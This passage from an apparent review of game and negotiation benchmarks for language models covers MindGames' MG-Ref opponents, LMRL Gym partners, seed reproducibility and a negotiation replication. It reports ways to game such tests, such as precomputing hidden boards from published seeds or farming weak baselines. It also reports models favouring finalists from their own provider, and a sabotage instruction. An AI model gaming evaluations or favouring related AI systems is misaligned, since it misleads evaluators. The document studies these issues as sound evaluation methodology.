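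The AUC of 0.82 can't be fairly compared with 0.67, because the behavioural measures come from the same games whose results they predict. In the coalition game, for example, one measure is the share of the resource a player demanded, which is closely tied to what it could win. These measures may help explain a result, but they aren't available before the game starts. Another language model scored several of them, and its scores exactly matched a second judge's only slightly more than half the time.

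The differences between the models were much smaller in the study's version without conversation. This is a good reason not to use BotzoneBench levels to predict how models will perform in dialogue.

### What a ladder for dialogue would need

A ladder of opponents depends on a clear order from easy to hard, but MiCRO's results with small, matched concessions showed that the toughest negotiator isn't always the most successful. Shoresh and colleagues also found that assertive play helped in some games and hurt in others.

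The evaluator could instead define difficulty by results. Each candidate buyer would negotiate with the same set of frozen sellers, and the buyers that left the sellers the smallest share of the gains would form the highest levels. The levels would apply only to that role and task, so buyers and sellers would need separate ladders.

This measure alone would be a poor guide for studying adaptation. Suppose one buyer gives every seller 45% of the gains, while another gives 25% to sellers who accept quickly and 75% to those who wait. If most of the frozen sellers accept quickly, the second buyer will seem the tougher opponent, but it also gives the tested model much more to learn. The evaluator should publish both the average result against each buyer and the best result that any seller has achieved.

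A negotiation gives more information about skill than a game with only wins and losses. If the seller's share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 64 independent dialogues give its average a margin of error of about ±4 points, compared with ±12 for a win rate near 50%. A ladder should therefore report the average share, counting a failed deal as zero.

Cooperative tasks have no winner, so a 50% rule does not apply. Comparing players within a game can also be misleading, because a player who spoils the cooperation may lower everyone's score equally. Shoresh and colleagues use "parallel games", in which two models play the same game separately with identical partners, so that the evaluator can compare their results. On a ladder, a model could pass a level if it did at least as well with the fixed partner as a chosen reference model did.

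The order of the levels may also be the opposite of what people expect. In Wang and colleagues' everyday scenes, models generally reached more of their goals with larger partners. A cooperative task may therefore be easiest with a very capable partner and hardest with one that misunderstands requests or forgets what it agreed to. If the partner made these mistakes too often, no tested model could succeed with it, which would create another floor.

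## MindGames and the problem of repeating an evaluation

A ladder of opponents is useful to later evaluators only if they can run the same opponents again, which is difficult when those opponents hold conversations. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and entrants of a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, describes an attempt to make this possible. The organisers released MG-Ref, a reference pool of frozen opponents.

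The competition used four games with very different amounts of talk.

| Game | Players | Talk | After an invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | None | Two in a row lose the game |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Free messages before each choice | The program substitutes "cooperate" |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | One-word clues | An illegal clue loses the game |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Free discussion and voting by day | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player |

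In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides troops among three battlefields. In Codenames, one member of each team gives clues to help a partner find the team's words on a board. In Secret Mafia, a game related to Werewolf, two Mafia members choose a victim each night.

From July to October 2025, teams could enter agents on an open ladder and keep revising them. The best teams then froze their agents for a final round, and the organisers reset all the ratings. One division accepted only open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, while the other had no restrictions on models. In all, 76 teams submitted 944 agents.

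The organisers published 29,571 games, including what each player saw and replied. Researchers can reanalyse these records, but can't use them to find out how an opponent would have answered a different message. More than a third of the games contain at least one recorded error, so anyone training an opponent on them should filter them first.

The prisoner's dilemma results are a poor measure of cooperation. The player with the highest total gets a reward of +1 and the others get −1. Three players who always cooperate share first place, but if one of them defects in the last round, that player wins alone. A bigger problem is that invalid replies are replaced with cooperation, so a model that never stated a valid choice would look like a perfect cooperator. The organisers recorded no errors in this game and acknowledge that the substitution rule is part of the reason.

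### Winning because others make mistakes

Invalid replies cause the most trouble in Secret Mafia. The two Mafia members play against four others and win once they are no longer outnumbered. Suppose they kill one player on the first night, which leaves two against three. If one of the three then sends two invalid votes in a row, the program removes that player, and the Mafia win without having deceived anyone.

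A player can gain rating points just by staying in the game while others break the rules. The MindGames organisers call this an error-survival confound. To show who was responsible, they count the games in which each agent made an error, the games in which another player did, and the games that ended because of either kind of error. The table gives the figures for five of the seven ranked agents in the small-model final.

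| Team | Games | Won | Agent made an error | Another player made an error | Another player's error ended the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 73% | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 64% | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 46% | 0 | 105 | 46 |
| Phoebus | 122 | 48% | 11 | 121 | 58 |
| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 14% | 111 | 92 | 53 |

Each of these agents played only one game without errors. The Phoenix agent caused many of the errors, but removing it wouldn't have solved the problem, because other players made errors in 92 of its 132 games.

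The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly reflect survival. They are right that the results are weak evidence of skill at deception, because so few games ran normally. There is less evidence that the leaders benefited more than the other agents from other players' errors. Another player's error ended 40% to 48% of each of the five agents' games, and Odyssean made no errors but won much less often than RLGaming. Errors therefore help to explain Phoenix's poor results, but not the order of the leaders. Most errors didn't end the game, so a fairer comparison would use each agent's win rate in games that finished normally, which researchers can calculate from the published records.

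The organisers suggest that other competitions treat a ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and failed games typically stop before half their expected length. The exact thresholds are a judgement, but Secret Mafia is well past both. Half of all games in the final contained an error, and failed games lasted fewer than 3 turns on average, compared with a normal 8 to 12.

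A scripted opponent that always sends valid replies removes part of this problem. The tested model can still send invalid replies, so evaluators should report those separately from its losses in normal play.

### What MG-Ref freezes

The organisers chose MG-Ref's members from the small-model division, looking for agents with high ratings and few errors. There are three for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games on a schedule that balances its seats and its exposure to each reference agent. The reference agents keep their ratings from the final as anchors, and only the new agent's rating changes.

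One member, the STARS agent, fits the description "low-error" badly, since it gave an illegal clue in 17 of its 69 Codenames games. Only the clue-giver can make this mistake, so if STARS gave the clues in about half of those games, it broke the rules in roughly half of the games where it could. The schedule makes STARS the new agent's clue-giver six times. The new agent will therefore probably lose about three games through its partner's mistakes, although the error counts will show the cause of these losses.

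The organisers describe the tournament as deterministic. Their seeds (the numbers that start a program's random number generator) fix the seating, roles and order of matches, but not what the players say.

It is less clear how completely the agents are frozen. The organisers refer to "reference checkpoints", which implies stored weights, and the division's rules required open-weight models, so evaluators could in principle keep a full copy of the weights. But the weights don't always fully determine how an agent plays. In2AI's entry, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning, uses different sampling settings for each game. STARS's model had no special training and chooses its moves by writing and running code, so its behaviour also depends on its prompts and software. The paper leaves such details to the accompanying code. Anyone who plans to rely on MG-Ref can test this by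 running it on a computer with no internet connection. If an agent stops working, part of it depends on a service that its owner can change or withdraw.

Evaluators could not have used the open division in the same way, because some of its entries were prompts for closed models such as GPT-5.

### LMRL Gym's simulated partners

Researchers were already releasing conversational opponents with their benchmarks in 2023. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) contains eight tasks for testing reinforcement learning methods. Three of them are conversations: Twenty Questions, a game of guessing someone's home city, and a negotiation between a car dealer and a buyer.

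For each guessing game, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write both sides of 1,000 conversations. They then trained one copy of GPT-2 medium, a small open model, to imitate the guesser and another to imitate the player who answers. They used these two models to generate 100,000 training conversations, and the answering model became the partner in the test. They built the car task in a similar way, with three types of buyer and three types of seller.

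OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote the original conversations. The small models trained on those conversations still run without it, so anyone with the released files can use the same partner.

The partner's origins may have affected the results. GPT-4 scored 96 out of 100 at Twenty Questions and 92 at guessing cities, better than every trained model, but it did worse than the best trained models on all the other tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues think it did well at the two guessing games because a related model, GPT-3.5, had written the partner's training data. They may be right, but GPT-4 did not lead in the car negotiation, where it scored 54 and the best method scored 57. Its broad knowledge of objects and cities is at least as good an explanation.

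Abdulhai and colleagues say they built the benchmark to compare training methods, not to measure how well a model talks to people. An evaluator who used the car buyer to test persuasion would have to check whether the buyer, a small model from 2019, can follow a current model's arguments.

### Why the same seed can produce a different conversation

Suppose an evaluator keeps a prompted buyer exactly the same and starts it with the same seed each time. The buyer picks each word by comparing a random number with the probabilities of the possible words. In this example, the seed always makes the first random number 0.62, and the buyer answers "Yes" if the probability of "Yes" is above 0.62.

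| Seller's message | Probability of "Yes" | Random number | Buyer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'd need 90. | 0.64 | 0.62 | Yes |
| I would need 90. | 0.60 | 0.62 | No |

The seller asks for the same price both times, but a trivial difference in wording changes the answer. The first dialogue ends in a deal, while the second continues with messages that have no counterpart in the first. Even if the two conversations later return to the same subject, they will have used different numbers of random draws, so the later draws won't match either.

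Making the buyer always choose its most likely word doesn't solve this, because the most likely word also depends on what the seller wrote. The evaluator would also have to make the seller repeat itself exactly, which is usually impossible when the seller is a model that runs on a company's servers.

Seeds are still useful for the parts of a test that don't depend on wording, such as hidden price limits, roles and the noise in a scripted concession. The evaluator should draw these values separately for each round, so that a longer sentence in round 2 doesn't change the concession in round 3.

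Repeating a dialogue evaluation therefore means reproducing the distribution of results, not the exact transcripts. The evaluator can compare the average price, its spread, the share of failed deals and the frequency of invalid replies between runs. Chance will produce some difference between any two of them, so the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and run enough dialogues to detect it.

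Evaluators can also check an open-weight opponent more directly. Its publisher can store a few hundred partial conversations with the probabilities that the opponent assigned to the next word in each. A later evaluator can feed in the same conversations and compare the probabilities. Small differences are normal, but large ones mean that the weights, prompt or software have changed.

### What has to stay the same

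| What to fix | How a change can affect the result |
|---|---|
| Opponent's weights and code | A retrained or compressed copy may bargain differently |
| Prompts for both sides | A new instruction or history format can change either player's strategy |
| Language parser | A stricter parser may discard a good offer because of its format |
| Sampling settings | More random word choice makes the opponent less consistent |
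| Seeds | New seeds can produce easier roles, limits or word boards |
| Rule for invalid replies | The same mistake can count as cooperation, a skipped turn or a loss |
| Rule for timeouts | A slow answer can count as a loss or remove the game from the results |
| Version of the tested model | An update can look like adaptation |

In MindGames, the organisers discarded any game with a timeout, which could inflate a slow model's score if its hardest games were also its longest. In the freight market, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 70B lost nearly all its deals to timeouts. The graphics card in that study didn't have enough memory to hold the whole model, so the model might have scored very differently on a card with more memory. Evaluators who use a time limit should therefore record the hardware too.

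The tested model's settings can also change during a study. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues switched the reasoning setting of the DeepSeek models partway through, so those models played carrier and shipper under different conditions. They report the change and say it didn't affect their main finding about timeouts, but the change makes the DeepSeek models' results in the two roles hard to compare.

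### Running a negotiation benchmark again

In a negotiation benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024, six parties to a building project discuss five issues in free text, and one language model plays all six. Each party has private scores for the possible outcomes and a minimum total that it will accept. After 24 rounds, the leading party proposes a final deal. The deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the two with a veto. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals meet this standard and 12 satisfy all six parties.

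Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested 14 models on the basic game. They also tested three models on all five of the benchmark's games and two models with 16 versions of the prompt, using 20 negotiations for each result. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite this study as a warning against treating any one leaderboard as settled.

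The table shows how often each of the three models reached a successful deal.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small did much better than GPT-4o mini in the base game but failed every time in game 3, where GPT-4o mini succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Their averages over the five games are almost the same, at 41% and 43%. An evaluator who used only one game could have ranked either model well above the other.

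Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison of models. That is fair for these two models but too strong for Qwen, which came first in four of the five games. Qwen also beat GPT-4o mini with all 16 versions of the prompt, although its lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points. The choice of measure mattered more than the prompt. If we count only deals that all six parties could accept, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 27 of the 320 negotiations with these prompts and Qwen in only 5.

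The original code also contained errors. When a model left out the tags that mark its public answer, the program could show the model's private notes to the other parties, and the benchmark counted this as the model leaking a secret. This error caused most of the reported leaks in the new runs, so the leak results mostly measured formatting mistakes. In addition, if the leading party failed to make a valid final proposal, the program used its last valid one instead, which raised the success rate.

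The parser may even have determined which models seemed worth testing. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), an earlier attempt to reproduce the benchmark, set out to test the claim that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer are unsuitable because they can't follow the format. With the more tolerant parser from Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached a deal in 65% of games, more often than GPT-4o mini.

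Only two models allow a direct comparison with the original results. Llama 2 13B's score fell from 57% to 30%, and Mixtral 8x7B's from 65% to 30%. The researchers compressed both models to fit on their hardware and also corrected the scoring, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the drops. Chance may also have contributed.

The effect of sabotage also differed between the two studies. In the original study, telling one party to sabotage the negotiation lowered GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 63%. In the new study, it made no difference to Qwen's rate and raised GPT-4o mini's from 55% to 90%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues still consider the claim about adversarial behaviour confirmed, because the saboteur's target did worse. That result supports the claim that models follow the instruction, but not that sabotage reliably harms the group.

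In the original study's scripted baseline, each party changed the previous proposal one issue at a time, in order of priority, until it reached its own minimum. Abdelnabi and colleagues hadn't released the code or defined "priority" precisely, so the new team couldn't match the published scores. They replaced the priority order with a random one, which anyone can reproduce. Their version succeeded in 63% of base games, compared with 37% for the original.

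Because one model plays all six parties, a low score can come from weak proposals or from unhelpful partners. Filling five of the seats with fixed agents would separate these causes, as long as the evaluator published the agents in full.

### The case for a pool that keeps changing

Even a perfectly preserved opponent can become less useful. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) argues that a game benchmark run only once becomes outdated as models, prompts and software change. It describes a system that keeps adding models and scheduling new matches on Game Arena, Google's platform where language models play each other.

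In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) makes a similar case for a game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion with a single winner. The benchmark can't saturate, because a new model can always beat the current leader. It is also hard to memorise, because the opponents are other language models that adapt. Murphy ranked 49 models over 999 games, with GPT-5.5 well ahead of the rest.

During the open stage of MindGames, some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline players that were always online. MG-Ref's fixed schedule prevents this but allows a new kind of cheating. Because the organisers published the seeds, a developer could generate all 36 Codenames boards with their hidden answers, or the secret roles in all 96 Mafia games, before the test. Developers can also train a model against a published opponent until it finds a weakness, as Piche and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-120B.

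A live pool has a different weakness in that a model's score depends on which other models are in the pool. Murphy found that models voting in the final round were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider. The effect was strongest among OpenAI's models, which also took the top three places. OpenAI's models might have received somewhat lower ratings in a pool with fewer of them.

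For measuring adaptation, a live pool also brings back the original problem of telling which side has changed.

### Keeping old and new results comparable

Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both designs by replacing only part of a pool at a time. Suppose a pool contains buyers A, B and C, and the next edition replaces A with D. The evaluator can use B and C as anchors to place D on the old scale. Plomecka and colleagues similarly hold the average rating of the unchanged baseline models constant when new models arrive.

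Each link between editions adds some error. If each link has a standard error of 30 Elo points and the errors are independent, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 60 points. Keeping at least one anchor for many years is therefore better than relying on a long chain of replacements.

An evaluator can keep some opponents hidden and use them as a held-out test. If a new seller does much better against the public buyers than against hidden buyers that earlier sellers found equally hard, some of its skill is probably specific to the public buyers. Hidden seeds would provide the same check for word boards and roles.

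Outside researchers can't inspect a hidden opponent or repeat its results. Secrecy also doesn't last if the tested model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives everything the opponent writes. Evaluators should therefore replace hidden opponents regularly and publish the old ones so that others can check past scores.

Each edition also needs a date and a complete record of its contents. Plomecka and colleagues pin the game definitions, model identifiers, prompts, parser versions and scoring rules for every release, along with seeds where available. They treat a model as a new entry if someone changes the software that connects it to the games.

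The same rule should apply to corrections. Fixing a parser is worthwhile, but it creates a new version of the test, so the evaluator should run a few unchanged models on both versions to measure the effect of the fix. The two models in both negotiation studies could have been used for this if Carrasco Pollo and colleagues had been able to run them uncompressed.
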